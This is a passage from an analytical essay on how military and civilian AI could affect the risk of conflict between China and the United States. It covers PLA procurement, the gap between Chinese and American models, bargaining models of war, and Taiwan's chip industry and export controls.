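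At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines. The parade showed that these vehicles exist, but not how much they can do without an operator. State media also used the term "intelligentized" loosely. The *People's Daily*, for example, applied it to the use of simulation to rehearse the parade.

China has also built drone carriers. The *Sichuan*, an amphibious assault ship with a catapult that can launch fixed-wing drones, began sea trials in November 2025. The Jiutian, a large drone designed to release smaller ones in flight, first flew the next month. Neither craft needs much AI to carry drones, but AI matters more once the drones are in the air and have to work together.

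Footage from 2025 shows the GJ-11, an uncrewed combat aircraft, operating with a crewed J-20 fighter. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported tests at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones that flew in formation and divided up reconnaissance tasks. That is more than the 80 aircraft in the earlier procurement request, but the two figures are hard to compare because small drones flying close together on a test range are much easier to coordinate than aircraft spread over hundreds of miles with an enemy jamming their radios. Wang and colleagues regard swarms as still in development. They note that in Ukraine, after years of war, operators still flew most drones by hand and the drones did not coordinate with each other.

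The PLA has reorganised to deal with some of these problems. In April 2024 it created the Information Support Force to build and run its networks, and in June 2025 it gave the force its own university.

### The civilian base in late 2026

China's civilian AI industry is much easier to measure, though the measurements disagree. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older American models on cyber tasks.

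Others use the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. In October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was close behind the best American model. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the same model much further behind.

| Source | What it compares | China's lag |
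|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability since 2023 | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, released June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| 박 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 3 points |
| Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 18 points (47 against 65) |

Chinese AI's apparent 15-point decline in a month arose because Artificial Analysis changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do less well, while American companies released stronger models. The date of a comparison therefore matters a good deal. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world when it was released in July, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's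 Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By September Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent in October.

Chinese developers may also have more reason to optimise their models for public benchmarks. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on the company's next model, argues that benchmark scores directly affect its share price. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest leading models in the British and American institutes' own cyber tests. A fair estimate of China's lag in late 2026 is six to nine months, with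 nine more likely if the recent restrictions last.

Some of those restrictions affect chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced processors in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. American developers have also made it harder to train other models on the outputs of theirs, a practice called distillation. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, though several of the leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. A developer that learns partly from its rivals' models can follow them closely but will find it hard to overtake them.

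China's other advantages may not help much at the frontier. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but cannot turn the surplus into computing power without advanced chips and memory. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still working at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks outsiders often mistake Chinese plans for achievements, a warning that also applies to the AI Plus targets.

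China is in a stronger position in robotics. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined. China also dominates the market for cheap drones and has a large self-driving vehicle industry. For a military that wants many inexpensive machines, this manufacturing base may matter more than a few months' difference between chatbots. Much of what the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024, such as sonar classifiers and ship tracking, does not need a frontier language model.

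### How a DeepSeek model might reach a PLA unit

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and research into military work. The PLA turned to commercial companies partly because state-owned arms makers had struggled to develop AI. At the July 2026 session, Xi told ministries and local governments to support the armed forces and called for an "integrated national strategic system", a phrase Chinese officials now often use for much the same policy.

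DeepSeek's language models show how the policy can work. The company, founded in 2023, trained its models on American chips and released their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests to deploy DeepSeek models in documents from before January 2025, when the company's R1 model made it famous.

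A military unit that wants a model like DeepSeek's publishes a request for bids. Many requests are open only to companies that are at least three years old, which would have ruled DeepSeek out at the time. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, an older contractor could bid instead, adapt the model to the unit's documents and install it on a closed military network. If the contract followed the usual timetable, the unit would have a version to try within six months. It could then order more, ask for changes or abandon the project, and outsiders would seldom learn what it had decided.

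DeepSeek would not have to cooperate, or even know about the contract. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out support tasks on its own at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters later reported that the vehicle used a DeepSeek model.

Chinese companies commonly release their models' weights. The German broadcaster DW reports that US limits on advanced chips led them to concentrate on open models that are good enough for most purposes. Epoch AI estimates that, since January 2026, the best open models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders, so one company's refusal to supply the PLA would hardly slow it down.

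### Whether the strategy is working

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue from the procurement requests that Beijing is following its words with purchases, and that America's lead in frontier models will not guarantee its armed forces a lead in using AI. Their March 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which CSET lists as *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), describes the PLA's rapid adoption of AI. McFaul, Bresnick and a colleague had earlier studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded by the PLA, and found that it was buying from a wider range of companies than before. These notices are better evidence than requests because the PLA had already chosen a supplier.

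Sceptics question whether the PLA is ready to use these systems. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* notes that Chinese theorists acknowledge unreliable data and the danger of machines acting beyond human control. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and a purge has removed many of the senior commanders who would have to make the new systems work together.

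Both sides have a point, because one describes China's effort and the other describes its results. Buying many small prototypes quickly is a sensible way to find out what works, but the number of prototypes is weak evidence of what a commander could rely on in a crisis. On present evidence, the PLA is clearly ahead of where it was in 2023, but nobody outside it can show that AI has made it much better at fighting.

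The shortage of data will hold back some uses of AI more than others. Peacetime provides new data every day on merchant ships, warehouses, the weather and American patrols near China, but not on air battles or attacks on submarines. AI is therefore likely to improve the PLA's surveillance and logistics before it improves its fighting, so its effect on how disputes start may come before its effect on how they escalate. If a dispute did escalate, Chinese commanders would have to decide how far to trust tools that had never been used in such a dispute.

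PLA authors have published little about that danger. Wang and colleagues found hardly any discussion of escalation in the articles they read, although officers may discuss it in private. One group at the National University of Defense Technology did warn that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action abroad, but they meant action by an unnamed "hegemonic country", presumably the United States.

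## Shifts in relative power, and disagreement about them

AI can make a dispute more or less likely before either side uses it in one. If leaders in Washington or Beijing expect AI to change who would win a war in ten years, they may confront their rival now or delay a confrontation. The two governments may also disagree about how much AI has already shifted the balance of power, and a settlement is hard to reach when both expect to win.

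### Why a fast-rising rival is hard to bargain with

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the commitment problem posed by a rising rival leads states to fight when the shift in power from one round of bargaining to the next is larger than what they would save by staying at peace.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period settles who holds it in both, and does 0.1 of damage to the declining state in each period. The rising state has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 60 per cent chance later. If the declining state fights now, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 2 and suffers 0.2 of damage, so fighting is worth 1.4 to it on average.

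If the declining state waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period, and only if the rising state gives up everything. In the second period, a war would be worth 0.3 to the declining state (a 40 per cent chance of 1, minus 0.1), so a rising state that could dictate terms would leave it 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.3. The declining state attacks, even though its rival would have handed over the whole prize in the first period to avoid a war.

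If the rising state's chance of winning goes up only to 40 per cent, a war in the second period would be worth 0.5 to the declining state. Waiting is then worth up to 1.5 to the declining state, which is enough for the two to agree. The rising state has to leave its rival at least nine-tenths of the prize in the first period but gets half in the second. With these numbers, peace fails once the rising state's chance of winning in the second period passes 50 per cent.

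The result also depends on which state sets the terms in the second period. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps all the gains from avoiding war. If war would also reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.1 per period, the rising state would accept 0.5 in the second period even with a 60 per cent chance of winning. Waiting would be worth 1.5 to the declining state, and peace would hold until the rising state's later chance of winning exceeded 70 per cent.

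In both versions, the speed of the shift matters more than its direction. If the same rise is spread over many periods, the declining state loses little by waiting one more period, so it never has to choose between fighting now and losing heavily. For patient states facing a single jump in power, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a quarter, the jump has to exceed 33 points, and if it destroys half, no jump is large enough.

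A war between the United States and China could destroy far more than half of anything they might fight over, since both have nuclear weapons. On this reasoning, no advance in AI would make an all-out war attractive to leaders who understood the damage. Limited action that leaders expect to bring them few losses, such as a blockade or the occupation of a small island, is a more realistic danger, and either would be a level 4 dispute.

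Powell applies the same condition to crises in which striking first is an advantage. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If AI gave an advantage to the side that struck first, it could therefore make a dispute escalate even if the long-run balance of power between the two countries were steady.

A government may also be tempted to fight because deterrence is expensive. President Eisenhower thought deterrence would work, but in 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying permanently ready to inflict more damage on the Soviet Union than it could inflict in return might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. The United States paid that cost and never attacked, so governments can evidently resist this temptation.

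### How fast AI could shift the balance

*U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists five pathways from military AI to conflict between the two countries. Four concern particular uses: decision-making and information, uncrewed systems, surveillance and reconnaissance, and command and communications. The other is a general Chinese military edge built from many separate improvements. Such an edge would presumably take years to build, which makes it less dangerous in Powell's terms than a single breakthrough.

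History gives some support to the slow version. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology changes the balance between countries more by spreading through the whole economy than by being invented in one of them. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain because its large numbers of ordinary engineers spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms made wider use of computers. Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The AI Plus targets for 2027 and 2030 are an attempt to correct that weakness.

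PLA writers seem to agree that integration matters, since Wang and colleagues single it out as the key to intelligentization. But an armed force may benefit from AI before the wider economy adopts it. Software that reliably found submarines would matter a great deal to a navy even if no factory used AI.

In an October 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now works at CNAS, supposed that the leading Chinese AI companies were six to twelve months behind the American ones, and that the US military was at least five years, perhaps ten, behind the best civilian AI. If adoption is that slow, a one-year lead in developing AI would make almost no difference on the battlefield.

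His estimate of the military's delay already looks too long for some uses. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), US forces used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and prepare strikes in the war on Iran, where they hit more than 13,000 targets. This kind of planning software can spread quickly because it runs on existing computers and needs no new aircraft or ships.

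Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take seriously the possibility of a much faster shift in relative power. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people, and the superintelligence that might follow. AI that improves AI could set off a rapid series of advances, and the country where this happened might gain a decisive advantage. In a 2023 survey they cite of 2,778 experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The same experts gave AI an even chance of reaching that level by 2047, but the expected date has moved much earlier since then.

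Sceptics argue that even brilliant designs must go through procurement, production and training before they add to military power. This is probably true of ships and missiles, but less so of software. The evidence suggests that military power will shift gradually over the next few years, with a small chance of an abrupt shift. That chance matters because governments that expect a breakthrough may act on that belief, whether or not one comes.

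### RAND's four competitions

Whether AI makes the balance of power shift faster is a separate question from whether the shift favours one country. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Burdette et al., 2026), divides the second question into four parts: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

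ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how RAND reasons about quantity using Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. For example, suppose 300 fighter jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, fought 950 drones. The jets would score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500, so the drones would win with about 300 left.

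The nine-to-one ratio comes from a comparison of the German Me 262 jet with the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and RAND treats it as about the largest advantage in quality that one advanced air force could have over another. RAND also estimates that a Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the American XQ-58, so 950 of the robots would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. The law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight, which drones short of range or radio contact could not do over the Taiwan Strait. Still, China has a large drone industry, so a contest in numbers ought to suit it better than one in small quantities of very advanced aircraft.

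The RAND study disputes the common expectation that AI will make the battlefield transparent, because AI can also help forces hide by managing decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. Combining readings from many sensors is also a mathematical problem that no known method solves quickly in every case, so a faster computer doesn't guarantee an answer. Edward Geist makes a similar case, which Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts with the fear that superintelligence would create a temporary opportunity for a disarming strike. If RAND and Geist are right, the PLA may gain less than it hopes from its heavy interest in tracking American ships, at least once the US Navy is trying to hide.

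The study expects neither a single AI general nor fully independent swarms to replace current command structures. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not, so the best method is still for senior commanders to set goals and let local units decide how to meet them. That may be awkward for the PLA, which already complains about its officers' judgement. In cyber operations, AI could help defenders by writing code with fewer flaws, though the AI would itself be a target.

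None of this points to a clear winner. RAND's main conclusion is that the advantage may go to the side that reorganises best, and armed forces tend to reorganise slowly. Slow reorganisation reduces the danger of a sudden shift in power, but the balance becomes harder for outsiders to judge, because a rival can observe new aircraft more easily than new ways of using them.

### A China that gains and a China that falls behind

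If China is gaining, the United States would be the declining power in Powell's model and might want to settle matters early. Some Americans see the trend this way. Scharre (2026) wrote that the technological dominance the US military has long relied on is waning, because drones and AI spread too easily for the United States to keep a lead in them.

If China were gaining power, it would have reason to avoid a war, because it could expect better terms by waiting. But it could also start more disputes. In Powell's basic model, a state is dissatisfied if it would get more by fighting than it has now. Suppose China holds 40 per cent of what is at stake, and war would destroy a tenth of the total value. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, China would expect to get 36 per cent of the original value by fighting, so it accepts things as they are. With a 60 per cent chance, it would expect 54 per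 cent and can credibly demand more. A fully informed United States would concede rather than fight, so the result could be more threats and displays of force without more wars.

If China expected to fall behind, Beijing would have the preventive motive, and there are precedents. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that the standard models predict rising states will keep the peace, yet Germany and Japan went to war while weak and rising. Monteiro and Debs argue that the models leave out how far a country's growth depends on the international economy. Japan attacked in 1941 after the United States had cut off its oil. A Chinese leadership that believed American restrictions would permanently hold back its AI might also doubt that its position would improve if it waited.

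China's best models have trailed America's by some months for several years. Beijing would have a reason to act if it expected this gap to widen quickly, for instance because American AI had started to improve itself. A steady gap would not give it that reason, because a country that is always eight months behind is not losing ground.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either government would go to war to stop the other from developing superintelligence. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and politicians tend to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not stop a rival's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to prevent activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might take such a risk again if it could see its rival's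 AI improving explosively.

James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders will act on what they believe, so a government might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never technically possible.

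Each government can worry about a different part of the balance of power. Washington may fear Chinese drones while Beijing fears American AI models, and both may conclude that waiting is dangerous. In Powell's model, the two sides cannot both reach that conclusion, because they agree on each side's odds of winning a war and one side's loss is the other's gain. In practice they may disagree about the odds, partly because AI is hard to measure.

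### Strength that is hard to see or prove

A government can count its rival's aircraft, ships and tanks and decide that fighting would be foolish. Scharre told Rodriguez that algorithms can't be compared this way. Nobody knows whether one country's swarming software is better than the other's until the two swarms fight. Rendall and colleagues add that even the tests AI developers use are imprecise and often misleading. Military tests are also mostly secret, and a government can't display software in a parade as it can weapons.

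A state with good military software may be unable to prove it works without making it less effective. For example, if the PLA had a program that could recognise a certain class of American submarine by its sound, merely announcing it would not convince Washington. Publishing a submarine's track would prove the claim, but the US Navy could then change the boat's route, speed or noise. Keeping the program secret would preserve its usefulness in war but give up its deterrent effect.

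Inspections would not easily solve the problem. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often identical in function, so an inspector would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. A state may also misjudge its own forces. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

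Such uncertainty can prevent a settlement. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100 points and each side loses 10 by fighting. If both sides put their own chance of winning at 55 per cent, each will accept as little as 45 points, so a deal is possible. If both put it at 65 per cent, each insists on at least 55, and their demands total 110 points, more than the prize is worth. With these losses, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent.

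In a 1995 article, Fearon pointed out a problem with this kind of explanation. Two sensible governments with the same evidence should reach similar estimates, and a government that sees its rival preparing to fight should wonder what the rival knows. Lasting disagreement therefore requires secret information or poor reasoning. AI gives governments plenty to keep secret. It also leaves more room for poor reasoning, because there has been no war between two AI-equipped great powers to learn from. People often overrate what AI can do. Scharre gives the example of drivers who died after trusting Tesla's Autopilot too much.

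Leaders can misjudge a rival's resolve as well as its strength. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Lead to War?*, Cronin worries that Chinese planners might trust a model's prediction that the United States would stay out of a fight over Taiwan. American warnings would then lose their force, because Beijing would think it already knew what Washington would do. Cronin also says the same tools could strengthen deterrence by giving China a more accurate view of the danger. The result would depend on the model's data, which contain no example of an American president deciding whether to fight China over Taiwan in the 2020s.

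### Expecting a quick victory

Overconfidence is most dangerous when leaders think a war will be short. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, Michael O'Hanlon argues that aggressors often expect to win quickly, partly because of a new technology that they think they have mastered first. In 1914, Germany planned to use its excellent railways to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. In 1941, it was so confident after its success in France that it sent troops into the Soviet Union without winter coats.

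Several of O'Hanlon's examples of overconfidence are American. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong. In 2003 the Bush administration expected precision weapons to make the invasion of Iraq easy. The government in Baghdad fell quickly, but the war continued for years. Vladimir Putin seems to have expected Ukraine in 2022 to go much as Crimea had in 2014. O'Hanlon thinks AI could be especially likely to encourage overconfidence because it might appear to offer a fast way to attack an enemy's leaders and communications.

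O'Hanlon's cases show that well-informed governments can wrongly expect a quick victory, even when they have recent experience of war. The PLA has no recent experience of war, and might have to judge its new systems largely from exercises and simulations. The cases can't be used to estimate how often new technology leads to war, because O'Hanlon chose wars that happened and went badly, and left out leaders who expected a quick win but held back. He also accepts that some wars are won quickly.

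The prospect of a quick result could affect the onset of a dispute and its escalation differently. Leaders who expect their opponent to back down may threaten force more readily. If the opponent does not back down, those leaders must either retreat or try to prove that their plan works.

### Whether better analysis would narrow the disagreement

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess at each other's progress. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, and that AGI might help governments predict each other's behaviour. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, because he thinks competition encourages companies and states to cut corners on safety, which makes speed itself dangerous. A race would also give both sides a reason to keep secrets, which would undermine the openness that Kreps's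 argument depends on.

Scharre sees a more immediate benefit in surveillance. If AI helps analysts spot troops and ships gathering, surprise attacks become harder, so states have less reason to attempt them. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, American intelligence agencies tracked the preparations in detail and shared much of what they found. During the war, drones made it difficult for either army to mass troops for an assault without being seen.

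The United States correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine and publicised its findings, but Russia invaded anyway. This suggests that even good intelligence about where forces are does not correct a leader's belief about how well they will fight.

Powell's account of the 1930s is a more serious problem for the hopeful view. Britain was at first uncertain how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By August 1939 the government was fairly sure that no concession it could accept would be enough. Learning more about its opponent made Britain more willing to fight. Better analysis should prevent wars caused by both sides overrating themselves, but it could hasten a war caused by a real and rapid shift in power, because the declining side would see the shift sooner.

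Smaller wars are another source of information. Chinese officers can learn about American AI by studying the war on Iran, and both countries have studied the war in Ukraine. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect such wars to speed up military competition by showing what AI can do. They think the effect on the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. The wars in Iran and Ukraine differ enough from a naval campaign around Taiwan that each side could draw the lesson it prefers.

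### Past power transitions and arms races

The classic evidence on shifts in power comes from A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler's *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of leading powers between 1860 and 1975, in periods of about twenty years, using national output as the measure of power. In ten cases one state was overtaking the other, and five of those led to major wars. None of the ten cases without overtaking did. If the five cases that led to war had been distributed at random among the twenty, all five would have fallen in the overtaking group less than one time in 50.

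That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because the cases are not independent. A single world war involves several pairs of great powers at once. The result is also weak evidence about which side starts the fighting, since it is consistent both with Organski and Kugler, who blamed dissatisfied rising powers, and with Powell's model, in which declining powers have the motive. Whether China has already overtaken America depends on the measure. Its output passed America's about a decade ago after adjustment for prices, though not at market exchange rates, and no war followed.

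Research on arms races has produced less consistent results. Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 great-power disputes preceded by an arms race became wars (82 per cent), compared with 3 of 71 others (4 per cent). Critics objected that he had divided the world wars into many separate disputes, most of which supported his finding. Paul Diehl combined those disputes and used a stricter definition of a military build-up. He found in 1983 that 3 of 12 disputes with a mutual build-up became wars (25 per cent), compared with 10 of 74 without one (14 per cent). With so few cases, this smaller difference could easily be chance.

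Susan Sample re-examined the question in the late 1990s and found that mutual build-ups were associated with escalation under both definitions she used. However, among the major powers, a group that includes the United States and China, the link largely disappeared after 1945, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

Paul Senese and John Vasquez treat arms races as one in a series of steps to war. Studying disputes since 1816, they find that disputes over territory are the most likely to lead to war, and that the danger grows when rivals also gain allies, build up their arms and confront each other repeatedly. The United States and China meet most of these conditions, but the main territorial dispute is between China and Taiwan, and the United States claims none of the land.

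These studies of arms races all start with disputes that have already begun, so they cannot show whether arms races make disputes more common. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead started with pairs of rival states and identified their arms races separately from their disputes. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have a militarised dispute, and more likely to go to war. This is the most relevant result for China and the United States, because it covers how disputes begin as well as how they escalate.

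A correlation between arms build-ups and disputes does not establish that the arms caused the disputes. Two governments that expect to clash over Taiwan will both buy more drones and probably have more disputes, even if the drones make no difference. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem, but some rivalries are more hostile than others, and greater hostility can cause both more arms spending and more disputes.

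It is also unclear whether the competition over AI is an arms race in the sense these researchers use. Scholars usually mean unusually high military spending driven by a rivalry. Scharre says AI does not fit this definition, citing a Bloomberg estimate that it accounted for about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He prefers to call it an "adoption competition", in which both countries have access to similar technology and each tries to be the first to learn how to use it.

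The budget figure was already a few years old when he cited it, and it leaves out the civilian investment that produces most military AI. Diehl's test for an arms race was whether both sides' military spending grew by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. China's announced defence budget grew by just over 7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, and America's grew more slowly in most of those years. On the usual definition, the two countries were close to an arms race at most, and AI was a small part of it.

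Leaders may still act as if they were in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American efforts to win such a race could lead it to start.

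## Chips, trade and domestic control

Civilian AI can change what the two governments would lose by fighting, even if it has no effect on who would win. Most of the advanced chips it runs on come from Taiwan, where China and the United States are most likely to fight a war. The United States limits sales of those chips to China, and China has responded with limits of its own. Chinese police also use AI to watch the public, which may affect how secure the country's leaders feel when dealing with foreign governments.

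### Taiwan's chips as a shield and as a prize

Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank. The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0* (2024) sets out the usual argument that an attack on Taiwan would cut off chips the world economy depends on, so other countries, above all the United States, would have to intervene. China would suffer too, because it also buys Taiwanese chips. The AI boom has strengthened the argument, because Taiwan produces virtually all the advanced chips used to train and run the leading AI models, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and security.

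In the earlier bargaining example, no deal was possible once the two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 120 per cent. If the loss of Taiwan's chips raised each side's losses from 10 points to 30, that limit would rise to 160 per cent, so the governments could be much more overconfident and a deal would still be possible.

Taiwan's chips may also make the island more worth fighting over. A commentator quoted by Defense Priorities, an American think tank, compares control of advanced chipmaking today with control of oil in the twentieth century. Suppose the chips raised the value of the prize from 100 points to 150 and left each side's losses from war at 10. A deal would then become impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than about 113 per cent, down from 120 per cent. The effect on peace therefore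 depends on whether the chips raise the losses from war or the value of winning by a larger proportion.

Chips and trade may not carry much weight in Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, China cares more about keeping unification possible than about any economic loss, and would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 fits this view, since it was about Taiwan's status and came long before AI chips mattered.

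### Whether captured factories could run

An occupier would find it hard to keep Taiwan's best factories working. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits (Pham and Scholten, 2026, *The Chain of Peace*), and TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, cannot run its most advanced factories without them. The machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, and the factories need imported chemicals. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) explains that American controls already cover chipmaking machinery and technical help with it, so the factories would probably lose foreign support as soon as China took them over. Chinese engineers might keep some older production lines running.

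This makes the factories a poor reason to invade, but China could gain from denying them to the United States, even if they never worked again. Suppose American companies receive 100 new AI chips a year, 95 of them from Taiwan, and Chinese companies receive 20, 5 of them from Taiwan. If a war closed the factories, American companies would receive 5 a year and Chinese companies 15. China would have damaged its own economy, but its companies would be adding more computing power each year than American companies.

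These figures are invented, and they exaggerate how quickly the change would matter. Chips already in American data centres would keep working for years, and American companies could expand production elsewhere. Still, a Chinese leadership that expected American AI to pull far ahead might count the closure of the factories as a benefit of war. That would add to the motive a country has, when it is falling behind, to fight before the gap widens.

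### Who would lose more from a blockade

The Council on Foreign Relations expects a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to cut world output by trillions of dollars and cause a depression. China would probably bear more of the total loss than the United States, because the fighting or the threat of it would be close to China's ports, its factories use large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips, and other countries might impose sanctions on it. But the United States would lose more in advanced AI chips.

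Taiwan can export chips by air, but it imports nearly all its fuel, and its chip factories use a great deal of electricity. A blockade that stopped gas tankers could therefore shut the factories without damaging them. China could also apply pressure more gradually, by inspecting some ships and letting others through. Other countries' reliance on Taiwan's chips offers little protection against this gradual pressure, because the factories would keep running.

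American export controls have weakened one deterrent to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips made there have less to lose if production stops.

### As production moves elsewhere

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, dates China's effort to make its own chips to about 2014, according to Tufts University. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made AI chips had taken over the home market by August 2026. If China depended less on Taiwan for chips, it would lose less by attacking the island, but it would also have less use for Taiwan's factories.

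TSMC is investing $165 billion in plants in Arizona, and some in Taiwan worry that the United States will have less reason to defend the island once it can make the chips at home. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that this is unlikely to happen soon, because with high American wages and utility prices the money will probably buy less than it appears to. It also argues that building the plants brings Taiwanese and American interests closer together, and that Beijing objects to the 2026 trade deal between Taiwan and the United States for that reason. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) also expects cooperation on chips to deepen American interest in Taiwan's security.

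As long as the Arizona chip plants rely on engineers and suppliers in Taiwan, they give Washington another reason to protect the island. That reason would fade if the plants could one day operate without them.

The risk also depends on which country stops needing Taiwan's chips first. Deterrence is weakest when China can do without those chips and doubts that the United States would fight for them. If China becomes self-sufficient while American companies still depend on Taiwan, China has less to lose and the United States has more reason to intervene, so a crisis would be harder to settle. The two countries are moving towards that position in AI chips.

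### Export controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The table lists the main American steps and the Chinese ones described in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Expands limits on chip technology and equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
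| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most of the world | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
| October 2025 | Agrees to delay a wider blacklist | Broadens the rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Trade truce in force | Pauses the October controls and the mineral ban |
| January 2026 | Allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Later restricts H200 imports |
| November 2026 | Plans a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods | Extends its pauses to January 2027 |

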